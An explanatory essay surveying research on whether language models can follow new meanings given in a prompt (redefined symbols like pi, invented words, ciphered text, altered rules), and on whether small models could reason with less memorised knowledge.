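# How language models learn new meanings for symbols from a prompt, and whether small models can reason as well with less memorised knowledge

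## What it means to learn a new meaning from a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, and people use it by typing a prompt, the text for it to continue. One example of a prompt is "Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π?" The model could answer 3 from memory, because writing that gives a value for π nearly always gives 3.14159, or it could answer 4 by using the new value in the prompt. Most people would easily answer 4.

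Xudong Shen submitted the π question to a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest, traced the difficulty in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) to a conflict between information from the training text, which shaped the model's internal numbers, and information in the prompt, which the model processes only when it is used.

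### From text to an answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of about 0.7 words per token for OpenAI's GPT-3. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it before the model takes account of the surrounding text. So the symbol π has the same embedding in a geometry textbook as in the prompt about 462.

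A fixed embedding cannot fully account for what a symbol means. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of variable names in code, which mean whatever the programmer has assigned to them, and words such as "vorpal" in Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*. In both cases, the reader has to work out the meaning from the symbol's role in the text.

Language models do something comparable through attention, the central operation of the transformer design that nearly all of them use. At each position in the text, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. After several layers, the numbers at the second π in the prompt can contain some information about "462". The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine these calculations, including the embeddings, and GPT-3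 has 175 billion of them.

Training sets the weights by next-token prediction. At every position in a stretch of training text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and it incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that did come next. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the total penalty is

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

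where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two. With natural logarithms, a correct token that had a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one that had a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then moves on to more text. The digits of π recur in that text, so weights that encode them earn a lower penalty. Facts and associations stored in this way are the model's memorised knowledge. Once training is over the weights stay fixed, and whatever the model does with 462, it does without changing them.

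A model that has had only this training is a base model. Companies usually add post-training, which is further training on instructions, on worked solutions, or with rewards for correct answers. This difference affects how to interpret almost any test. A base model that follows a redefinition learned to do so by predicting text, whereas a commercial chatbot may have had a lot of direct practice at following instructions in prompts.

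Post-training has also produced what companies call reasoning models. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models trained to write out their intermediate steps before they answer. Writing out the steps makes the π question easier. If the model first writes "π is now 462, and the first digit of 462 is", the new value is only a few tokens back when the model has to answer, and the sentence has only one sensible continuation.

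### In-context learning

In-context learning is doing a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The term comes from Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3. They described training as an outer loop that slowly changes the weights over a huge body of text, and used "in-context learning" for the inner loop that runs within a single prompt. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had shown this ability only weakly, scoring 4% on one set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues hypothesised that a much larger model would do better.

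A prompt can specify a task with an instruction, worked examples, or both. Brown and colleagues called a prompt "zero-shot" if it had an instruction and no examples, "one-shot" if it had one example, and "few-shot" if it had as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and typically needed thousands of examples for each new task.

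*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple few-shot example. The prompt contains the statements that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples, but the fact about Curie comes from the weights. The π prompt is different because it also contains the fact the model needs.

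The ability surprised researchers because the training penalty described above contains no term for learning a task, following an instruction or accepting a definition. Earlier systems that could learn from a handful of examples had mostly needed meta-learning, in which developers train a model on many small tasks so that it gets better at picking up new ones. Xie and colleagues add that few-shot prompts do not look much like the training text. A biography moves from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a prompt listing people and their nationalities might.

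A model can learn a simple rule from examples in its prompt (in-context learning) even if its training data contained none of the instructions and textbook exercises found in human writing. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* with Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA sequences. They gave it puzzles in which it had to work out a hidden rule from examples and apply it to a new case. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, as it did for language models on the same puzzles. With only one example, though, Evo2 did far worse than always guessing the most common output.

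It is less clear how much of this is learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognised tasks from its training, and they thought the answer probably varied by task. The ability to translate, for example, had to come from training. Some of their better evidence for new learning came from word-scrambling puzzles. GPT-3 could rarely solve these from an instruction alone, but with 100 examples it solved 38.6% of those with rotated letters and 40.2% of the easier anagrams. They took this as a sign that the model learned to solve the puzzles from the prompt, though they could not confirm that such puzzles were absent from the training data. The examples may also have only clarified what sort of answer was wanted.

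*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that in-context learning cannot work on tasks wholly unrelated to those in training. A test of new meanings therefore has to specify which part of the task is new.

### Invented words, redefined words and disguised problems

An invented word has no meaning in the training data, so no stored meaning competes with the one in the prompt. Brown and colleagues gave the best-known examples. They showed GPT-3 the definition of a "whatpu", a small furry animal native to Tanzania, and a sentence that used the word. They then defined other made-up words and had the model write the sentences. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who was given one by an uncle and loved to play it at home. Given "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it wrote a slightly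 awkward sentence with the past tense "screeghed". The demonstration covered five words in one sitting and was not scored.

A model that uses an invented word correctly can attach a meaning to a new name and use it, but this does not show that it can reason without memorised knowledge. The definition of a Gigamuru mentions a musical instrument, and the model needed stored knowledge to write that people play instruments and give them as presents. Only the link between the name and the thing was new. An invented word has no old meaning to interfere, so a model that fails either did not pick up the definition or could not work with it. These two problems can occur separately. In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, the internal numbers of several models came to reflect a new arrangement of words laid out in the prompt, but the models still struggled to use that arrangement in a simple task that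 followed.

A redefined word already has a meaning in the model's weights, which competes with the new one. If a model answers the π question correctly by applying the definition, this shows that information in the prompt can override an association in the weights. However, a model that simply copied the first digit of the nearest number would also answer 4. The characteristic failure, called anchoring, is to answer 3, using the usual value of π even though the prompt has replaced it. To attribute this failure to memory, an experimenter needs to test the same model with a prompt that gives the value 462 to an invented word. If the model then answers correctly, it can do the reasoning, and the old meaning of π caused the error.

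The probabilities a model assigns to words show this competition between the new meaning and the ordinary one. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, to interpret one common word as another and then gave it a sentence to complete. For example, the model might be told that "letter" means "mouse" and given the opening "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But a single intervening sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way, about a mouse eating crumbs, was enough to make the model favour the ordinary word again.

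People routinely redefine words outside the laboratory. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) cite a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, so a duty to report misuse of the Trademarks does not cover a similar unlisted name. On Shen's redefinition items, they found that OpenAI's GPT-6-astra follows the stated meaning 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%, so the problem has nearly disappeared for some current models but remains large for others.

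Wu and Xiao also have evidence that models handle redefined words differently from invented ones. They built vocabularies for a fictional trading desk and restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions about the terms without giving the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions wrong for redefined common words, 25% for invented words and 15% for words in their usual sense. GPT-6-astra's error rates were lower but followed the same order, at 37%, 13% and 4%. Redefined words cause more errors because their usual meaning suggests a plausible wrong answer, whereas unfamiliarity alone would produce the most errors on invented words. A model drafted the questions and answer key, so the order of the three classes is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

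A disguised problem keeps a familiar structure and changes the symbols. Huang and colleagues use a substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another throughout, so that "a big banana" becomes "e cop cekeke". The spacing and the pattern of repeated letters survive, and with enough text they can be used to recover the original. Breslow and colleagues disguised their puzzles in a similar way. Each puzzle applied a rule to a string of eight zeros and ones, such as reversing it. They wrote zero and one as two random digits for the language models and as two random DNA letters for Evo2, choosing new ones for each trial. If 7 stands for zero and 2 for one, then reversing 77777722 gives 22777777, and what the model has stored about sevens and twos doesn't help.

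A model that solves a disguised problem can work from structure when the usual names are missing. Its success does not show whether it reasons directly over the new symbols or translates them back into familiar ones and then relies on memory as before. A failure is hard to interpret without the same model's score on the undisguised version, so the gap between the two scores is the useful measure. A large gap suggests that the original score depended heavily on familiar wording, although part of the gap may reflect the extra work of keeping track of strange symbols. The choice of symbols also matters. A disguise made of ordinary words, such as "mouse" for zero, redefines those words, so their memorised meanings compete with the new ones.

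### Two questions about training and memory

These cases first raise the question of how next-token prediction produces such reasoning at all. Training penalises the model only for its predictions of the next token in existing text, yet it somehow produces weights that let the model take the value 462 from a new prompt and use it sensibly.

The second question is whether a small model could match a large one by relying less on memorised knowledge. Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that a large model has a very wide range of skills, most of which are not needed for any single task, and suggested that much smaller models might in principle be enough for specific tasks. A bolder idea is the reasoning core, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core". This is a small model that keeps the ability to solve problems but gives up most of the facts. The π prompt makes this idea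 look attractive, because a model that had not memorised a value for π could not be misled by it. The Gigamuru example suggests the opposite, because GPT-3 could use the new word only by drawing on what it had memorised about instruments, gifts and homes. Whether a reasoning core would work depends largely on whether training can remove knowledge like the value of π and keep knowledge like what instruments, gifts and homes are.

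## Tests with invented words and disguised vocabulary

In 2020, Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write sentences about Gigamurus but did not score them, so the demonstration did not show how often a model gets a new word right. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a test with right and wrong answers.

The researchers built the test from Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences where changing one word changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The researchers replaced this key word with an invented one and supplied a dictionary definition. For example, "feared" became "plested", where to plest is to be scared of something or to want to avoid it. The test has 496 such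 items from two older collections, Winograd and the harder WinoGrande.

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and five worked examples in the prompt, answered 78.6% of the Winograd items correctly with invented words, compared with 95.6% with the original words. On WinoGrande it scored 68.5% with invented words and 85.8% with the original ones. Guessing would give 50%, and PaLM fell to about 52% when the researchers withheld the definitions, so it was using them. With the invented words, ten volunteers scored 91.7% on Winograd and 83.3% on WinoGrande. The smallest PaLM and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 did little better than chance.

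Part of PaLM's loss probably came from the distraction of an extra definition. When Eisenschlos and colleagues kept the original word and put its definition in front of the sentence, the score on Winograd fell from 95.6% to 85.5%, although the definition added no new information. When they replaced the word with an invented one and left the definition in front, the score was 72.2%. On that comparison, the new word lowered the score by about 13 points. The headline score of 78.6% came from prompts with the definition at the end. That version of the test compares how probable the definition is after each reading of the sentence. A model might do fairly well by associating fear of violence with councilmen, without connecting the definition to "plest". The lower scores with the definition in front are therefore better evidence of learning a word.

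PaLM did better, at 88.4%, when the prompt gave a synonym instead of a definition, which suggests that linking a new word to a familiar one is easier than building a meaning from a description. When given a definition, the model may simply find the familiar English word that fits and carry on as usual. To check this, the researchers wrote twenty items around concepts with no single English word, such as the Spanish "estrenar", to wear a piece of clothing for the first time. PaLM scored 76% on them, about the same as on the main test, though twenty items is a small sample.

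They also gave existing words new definitions. PaLM then scored 75.6% and 60.4%, both lower than with invented words. Wu and Xiao tested much newer models and also found lower scores with redefined words than with invented ones.

### Words coined after training

Most invented words, like "Gigamuru", are new labels for old concepts, but real neologisms often come with new concepts. Researchers can also compare the date a neologism first appeared with a model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, did this for Korean. They collected 4,271 neologisms with the year each was first recorded and tested 21 models on them. The averages below are for 13 commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

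| What the model receives | What it has to do | Words from before its cutoff | Words from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | Define it | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| The word in one sentence | Define it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| A sentence with a gap, and four options | Choose the missing word | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| The word and its definition | Identify how speakers formed it | 57.2% | 59.3% |

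Seeing the word in a single sentence raised the share of correct definitions by about 20 points for words from after the cutoff. The two rows do not cover exactly the same words, because some neologisms had no suitable example sentence. A cleaner comparison uses only the newer words that a model had failed to define without a sentence. Given one sentence, the models correctly defined 25.8% of these.

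Defining a word from one sentence is hard because the sentence often leaves several meanings open. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 42% of its newer words correctly from a sentence and 70% with web search. Kim and colleagues also ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have lowered the scores. Models score much higher when choosing a missing word, and they still score 85.9% on words they could not define. However, they can often find the answer by ruling out the other three options, so a correct definition is stronger evidence that a model has learned the word.

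A model can also define a word shown on its own without having memorised its meaning. The commercial models defined 19.5% of the newer words whose parts make the meaning plain but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones, presumably because they worked out the plainer words from their parts. This can also go wrong, as when a model reads the acronym in "taco trade" as the ordinary word "taco".

The last row of the table covers questions about how a word was formed. For example, one Korean word for a sudden awkward silence keeps one syllable from each of three longer words, so the right answer is "abbreviation". Other options include joining whole words and adding an affix. Supplying the definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for newer words but only 3.3 points for older ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to change, even with the correct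 definition. This effect would be related to anchoring.

A simpler explanation is that a definition adds little if the model already knows the word. In the paper's breakdown, the definition added 5.3 points for older words that the models could not define and 0.2 points for those they could, which both explanations predict. A follow-up experiment supports resistance somewhat better. When three leading models received the word's component parts as well as its definition, they corrected only 20% to 31% of their remaining errors on older words. But the most persistent errors were in categories that human annotators also confuse, such as joining words and adding an affix. The finding is also about word structure, so it is at best indirect evidence about new meanings.

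### Recognising a task and learning one

In all these tests, most of the prompt is in ordinary language and the task is often familiar. The tests therefore leave open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, a question Brown and colleagues raised about GPT-3. Researchers call these two processes "task learning" and "task retrieval". Suppose a prompt contains twenty product reviews, each marked positive or negative, and then a new review. A model could classify the new review by learning the task from the marked reviews, by recognising the task from its training, or by a mixture of the two.

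Some researchers have tried to separate the two by replacing the answers with arbitrary symbols. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, objected that the reviews remain readable, so the model can still recognise the task. They disguised the reviews instead and left the answers unchanged.

They first choose part of the model's vocabulary to disguise, 60% of it in the test with Amazon beauty reviews. A consistent cipher gives each chosen token one fixed replacement throughout the prompt, and no two tokens share a replacement. An inconsistent cipher disguises the same tokens but uses a new random replacement for each occurrence. The example below uses one labelled review instead of twenty and disguises "great" and "soap".

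| Version | Labelled example (positive) | Review to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Great soap, great price. | The soap smells great. |
| Consistent cipher | Window river, window price. | The river smells window. |
| Inconsistent cipher | Ladder river, Tuesday price. | The cotton smells engine. |

Both disguised versions keep "price" and "smells", which may be enough for a model to recognise product reviews and use what it learned about them in training. Only the consistent version links the labelled example to the new review, by using "window" in both, whereas "engine" in the inconsistent version has no link to anything before it.

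More formally, let h be the rule that takes an original review x to its answer, and let c be the cipher. The model receives c(x) and has to produce h(x). If c is consistent, it has an inverse c⁻¹ that recovers the review, so the answer is h(c⁻¹(c(x))) and the examples provide evidence about c⁻¹. An inconsistent cipher has no inverse to learn. Fang and colleagues therefore estimate task learning as

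accuracy with the consistent cipher − accuracy with the inconsistent cipher.

Subtracting removes most of the help from task retrieval, since the leftover clues are the same in both conditions. It also deals with the objection that disguised text is hard to read, because both versions are about equally strange. To keep the comparison fair, Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency. They also chose labelled examples that contained the disguised tokens from the new review, so that the model could learn them.

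The table below shows the accuracy of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, with 20 examples in each prompt. Each cell gives the accuracy with the inconsistent cipher, then with the consistent one.

| Task | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 64.7% → 72.3% (+7.6) | 77.7% → 82.0% (+4.3) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 58.3% → 63.1% (+4.8) | 71.8% → 76.9% (+5.1) |
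| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | 29.7% → 31.9% (+2.2) | 39.6% → 42.2% (+2.6) |
| Resolving a reference (WinoGrande) | 53.7% → 55.5% (+1.8) | 70.1% → 71.4% (+1.3) |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and with 50 examples the smaller model's gain on Amazon reviews grew to 10.1 points. Three other models of similar size also mostly improved, though Gemma 2 and OLMo gained nothing on some of the harder tasks. These models therefore seem to learn something from the prompt that they could not have stored in training.

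The larger model was more accurate throughout, but it gained no more from a consistent cipher than the smaller one did. The extra parameters may have improved task retrieval and done little for task learning, which would fit the idea that a small model can reason as well with less memorised knowledge. I would not put much weight on this, because the 70-billion-parameter model had less room to improve. It could already classify 77.7% of the Amazon reviews correctly from the words that survived an inconsistent cipher, including some that consistency might otherwise have helped with.

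It is also unclear how much the models decipher. A model could classify "The river smells window" based on the tendency of "window" to occur in positive reviews, without inferring that it stands for "great". Fang and colleagues looked for evidence of deciphering in the predictions that the 8-billion-parameter model forms partway through its calculations. As a replacement token recurred, the model began to rank it above the original token in the places where the original belonged. They describe this evidence as promising but weak. A general tendency to repeat recent tokens could produce a similar pattern, because a consistent cipher repeats its replacements much more often than a random one does.

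### Disguised plans and puzzles

Planning takes more reasoning than classifying a review, and the best-known disguised test of it is Mystery Blocksworld, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University devised. In ordinary Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build a required arrangement, and the prompt states what each action does and when the hand may perform it. The Mystery version calls picking up a block "attack", stacking it "overcome", and an empty hand "harmony". The renaming leaves the rules unchanged, unlike a switch to base-9 arithmetic, so a correct plan for one version becomes a correct plan for the other once the names are swapped.

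In 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The model could evidently plan with unfamiliar names, but much less reliably. Possible causes include the loss of wording that appeared in many training examples and interference from the usual meanings of redefined words like "attack".

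In a linguistics olympiad, school students see a few sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and work out enough of its grammar to translate new ones. A language model may already know the language, and a model that can translate Welsh doesn't need to work out Welsh grammar from the examples. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore disguises the languages in 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems by changing their spelling.

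Carelessly changing letters would make many of the puzzles unsolvable. For example, the Turkish suffix for "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The solver has to notice that each pair of vowels goes with one form. A random shuffle of letters would break up the pairs, so Khouja and colleagues allowed e and i to change places with o and u only as a pair. *Evsiz* ("homeless") might become *ovsuz*, and *tuzsuz* ("without salt") would become *tizsiz*, which disguises the Turkish spelling but keeps the pattern. They wrote separate rules like this for every problem, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the same steps could still solve a sample of the disguised problems.

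The test contains 6,995 questions, with up to six disguised versions of each problem, and only exact answers count. The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised ones, 48%, with 81% at the easiest level and no more than 31% at the hardest. Reasoning before answering helped a good deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the disguised problems with its reasoning mode on and 30% with it off.

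Some of the difference between original and disguised scores comes from stored knowledge. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, in some cases because it could write correct Welsh, but no more than 3% of the disguised ones. The models had probably not just memorised the published answers, though, because their scores also fell on disguised versions of the 2025 problems, which the researchers used before they were published.

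Part of the drop may come only from the extra work of reading strange text. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a disguised version of six fairly easy problems, and performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised ones. This shows that a drop can occur without any recitation. The 5.7% shouldn't be subtracted from the models' loss of about 11 points, because the people had different problems and read letters rather than tokens.

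Tokenisation adds a difficulty that people do not have. The tokeniser keeps common strings whole, so it may represent a familiar Turkish word with one or two tokens. It might split *ovsuz* into several, perhaps in the middle of the suffix that the model has to identify. In WinoDict, accuracy showed no clear relation to the number of tokens in an invented word. This is mildly reassuring, but those tests put a single invented word in a plain English sentence, whereas nearly all the evidence in a disguised language puzzle is in the strange spelling.

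Khouja and colleagues point out that disguise hurts models' performance most in languages with plenty of text online, as one would expect if the models had been relying on knowledge of those languages. But token-splitting software also tends to work best for such languages, so disguise would do the most harm there even without that reliance. A more useful finding is that the gap narrowed when the prompt supplied the correct reasoning. This suggests that a large part of the problem was working out the rules of the language, since a model given those rules must still read and write the altered spelling.

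Another option is to remove evidence but leave the text readable, so that strange spelling cannot explain the results. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes individual examples from linguistics puzzles and records which questions depend on each one. A model that still answers correctly without the necessary example must have guessed or used outside knowledge.

For these reasons, I think a model's successes on disguised problems are better evidence than the size of its drop in score. When GPT-5 solves a puzzle in altered spelling, it has almost certainly worked out the answer from the prompt, because no training text contains the altered version. Reliance on stored knowledge is only one of several possible explanations for a failure on a puzzle that it could solve in the original spelling.

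Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, have done very well on fresh puzzles in ordinary spelling. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on the problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, which had 255 human contestants, before any model could have trained on them. Members of the official jury marked the answers by the same standards they applied to people. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal, though knowledge of related languages may have helped it. The contest also included systems that had to run on a single modest graphics card in 30 minutes. The two that the organisers submitted to the jury scored in the range of the bottom 5% of human contestants. This result is discouraging for small models, but the systems differed from Claude in computing time as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer parameters.

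### Longer unfamiliar material

Redefined symbols and short puzzles fit in a few lines. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from longer material, as a new employee may have to learn from a manual. It has 500 documents or collections of data, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some contain the laws of a fictional country or the rules of an invented game. Others alter real material, such as a scientific definition, or cover specialised subjects that seldom appear in training text. The writing is mostly ordinary prose, so odd spelling is not an obstacle.

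GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, and ten leading models averaged 17.2%. A model without access to the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so memorised knowledge was rarely enough on its own. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment, and somewhat better when the document stated the rules. Among later results, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed 20.5% for MiniMax M3 in June 2026. That is below GPT-5.1's score, and it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

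Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements for each task, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement independently with a probability of 92% would solve only about a quarter of such tasks, since 0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25. A score of 23.7% therefore need not mean that the model learned little from the documents. Real failures probably cluster in particular tasks, so 92% is not an estimate of GPT-5.1's accuracy on single requirements.

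One published failure involves the manual for an invented drone delivery system. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative procedure left out the compulsory airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four requirements and scored zero.

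Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, allowing more than one per answer. For GPT-5.1, 55.3% of failed answers ignored something in the document, 61.5% misapplied something from it, and 35.3% broke formatting instructions. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, and all the models did worse as the documents became longer. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from tracking many details at once, which would also be hard with familiar material. CL-bench has no matching tasks based on facts the models already know, so we cannot tell how much of the difficulty comes from the material being new.

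## Tests that give a familiar symbol or rule a new meaning

A prompt that redefines π changes one number and leaves the rest of the question familiar. Such prompts are usually short and in plain English, so strange spelling and long documents cannot explain a wrong answer. The most obvious difficulty is that the model's weights already store the familiar answer.

### Redefined symbols and larger models

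Shen's π question belongs to a set of 1,244 items called Redefine. Each item gives a common symbol or word a new meaning, sets a small task that uses it, and offers two answers, one based on the new meaning and one on the old. McKenzie and colleagues gave a random sample of the items to paid workers, who chose the intended answer every time.

The researchers then tested several series of models, each with versions of different sizes. Most of the models had received only next-token training. Each model's choice was the one of two answers it gave the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In every series, the smallest model scored above 50% and outscored the largest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored 50% or less. These models included Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest tested. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models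 get larger or train for longer.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Another possible explanation is that a very small model associates π with 3 only weakly and favours 4 just by copying from the prompt. Its score would then fall as it learned more about π, even if its ability to apply a definition never changed. Redefine cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no matching items with invented symbols.

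Two other winning tasks from the contest involve a similar conflict. In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with a different word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 did worse on this than every version of GPT-3. In the other, the model had to copy a sentence that contained a mistake, and larger models more often corrected it. This tendency was stronger in some models that had been through post-training, which was supposed to make them better at following instructions.

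Entrants in the contest were looking for tasks on which larger models do worse, and prizes went to the 11 of 99 submissions that showed this inverse scaling most convincingly. The results show that such tasks exist but are only weak evidence of how common they are. In experiments with flipped labels, by contrast, larger models followed the new meaning more readily. GPT-6-astra got almost every item right when Wu and Xiao retested Redefine, so the decline on that task did not continue indefinitely. That model has also had extensive post-training, so its score does not show whether size or training reversed the trend.

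### Swapped functions in Python

In the programming language Python, `len` measures the length of a value and `print` displays a value. A programmer can swap the two names with one line, `len, print = print, len`. After that line, code to display the length of x must be written as `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested language models on Python code in which the names of two built-in functions had been swapped. They took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each with a written description and at least two built-in functions, and added a line at the top that made the swap. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to the same code with the two names exchanged.

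The models came from OpenAI, Meta, Salesforce and Google, had between 80 million and 175 billion parameters, and all preferred the wrong version of the code every time. Because accuracy was zero at every size, the inverse scaling appeared only in the models' confidence. The larger versions of GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, preferred the wrong code more strongly than the smaller ones. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had further training on programs, showed little trend. The larger of OpenAI's two Codex models, also trained on code, preferred the wrong code less strongly than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

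Chatbots also did badly. When the researchers showed them both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct, two Claude models chose the right one 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models systematically preferred the familiar version.

The wrong answer in this test is published code that the models may have seen in training. They could prefer it partly because they remember that particular function, and not only because they remember what `len` normally means. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested GPT-3 after swapping less standard functions, ones that are not built into Python. It still preferred the published code, but less strongly. The models could have memorised the published code in either case, so the difference is some evidence that the familiarity of the swapped names has its own effect.

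### Familiar tasks under altered rules

A prompt can also change a rule without changing the usual meaning of any word. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, including those below.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 |
| Running or writing Python programs | The first item in a list is number 0 | The first item is number 1 |
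| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting positions | Knights and bishops exchange places |
| Locating objects by compass direction | Standard map directions | Directions swapped or rotated |
| Finding guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned |

In base-9 addition, the usual and altered answers can be close. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 25 and 37, start with the units: 5 + 7 is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which makes the answer 63. A model that ignores the instruction and works in base 10 will answer 62.

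Wu and colleagues also checked whether each model had understood the altered rule. In the arithmetic task, they asked for the number that follows a given one; in base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so its failures on the main task seldom came only from overlooking the instruction.

The four models tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, mostly did better than guessing under the altered rules. But they did consistently worse than under the usual rules, and in some arithmetic tests accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Asking the models to think step by step did not close the gap. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed it, but the benefit levelled off while a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

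The errors suggest that familiarity matters. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Difficulty does not explain this well, since base 16 needs six extra digits. Similarly, of the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", which many guitarists use.

As the sums got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of memorisation. However, there are about 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised most of the answers. It more likely learned a method that works well in base 10 and transfers poorly to other bases. This matters for the idea of a reasoning core because removing what a model has memorised could remove some of its methods as well as facts.

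The results also gave evidence of more general reasoning. On most tasks, the models that did best under the usual rules also did best under the altered ones, and variants that were harder under the usual rules tended to be harder under the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together. Compass directions were an exception. GPT-4 was the most accurate under the usual directions and lost the most accuracy when they changed, while PaLM 2 started lower and lost the least. The companies had not published the sizes of these models, so the results reveal little about the effect of size.

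An altered rule often also changes how hard a problem is. The researchers tried to keep the difficulty similar but acknowledge that this is not always possible. For example, finding a note in a melody that has moved to a new key may take two steps instead of one. The main scores also count only correct answers, so they do not show how many of the wrong answers in base 9 were the base-10 sum and how many were other mistakes.

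### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) separated these two kinds of error. It tested 19 models from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon on redefinitions of 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and 16 units of measurement, such as the minute and the kilogram.

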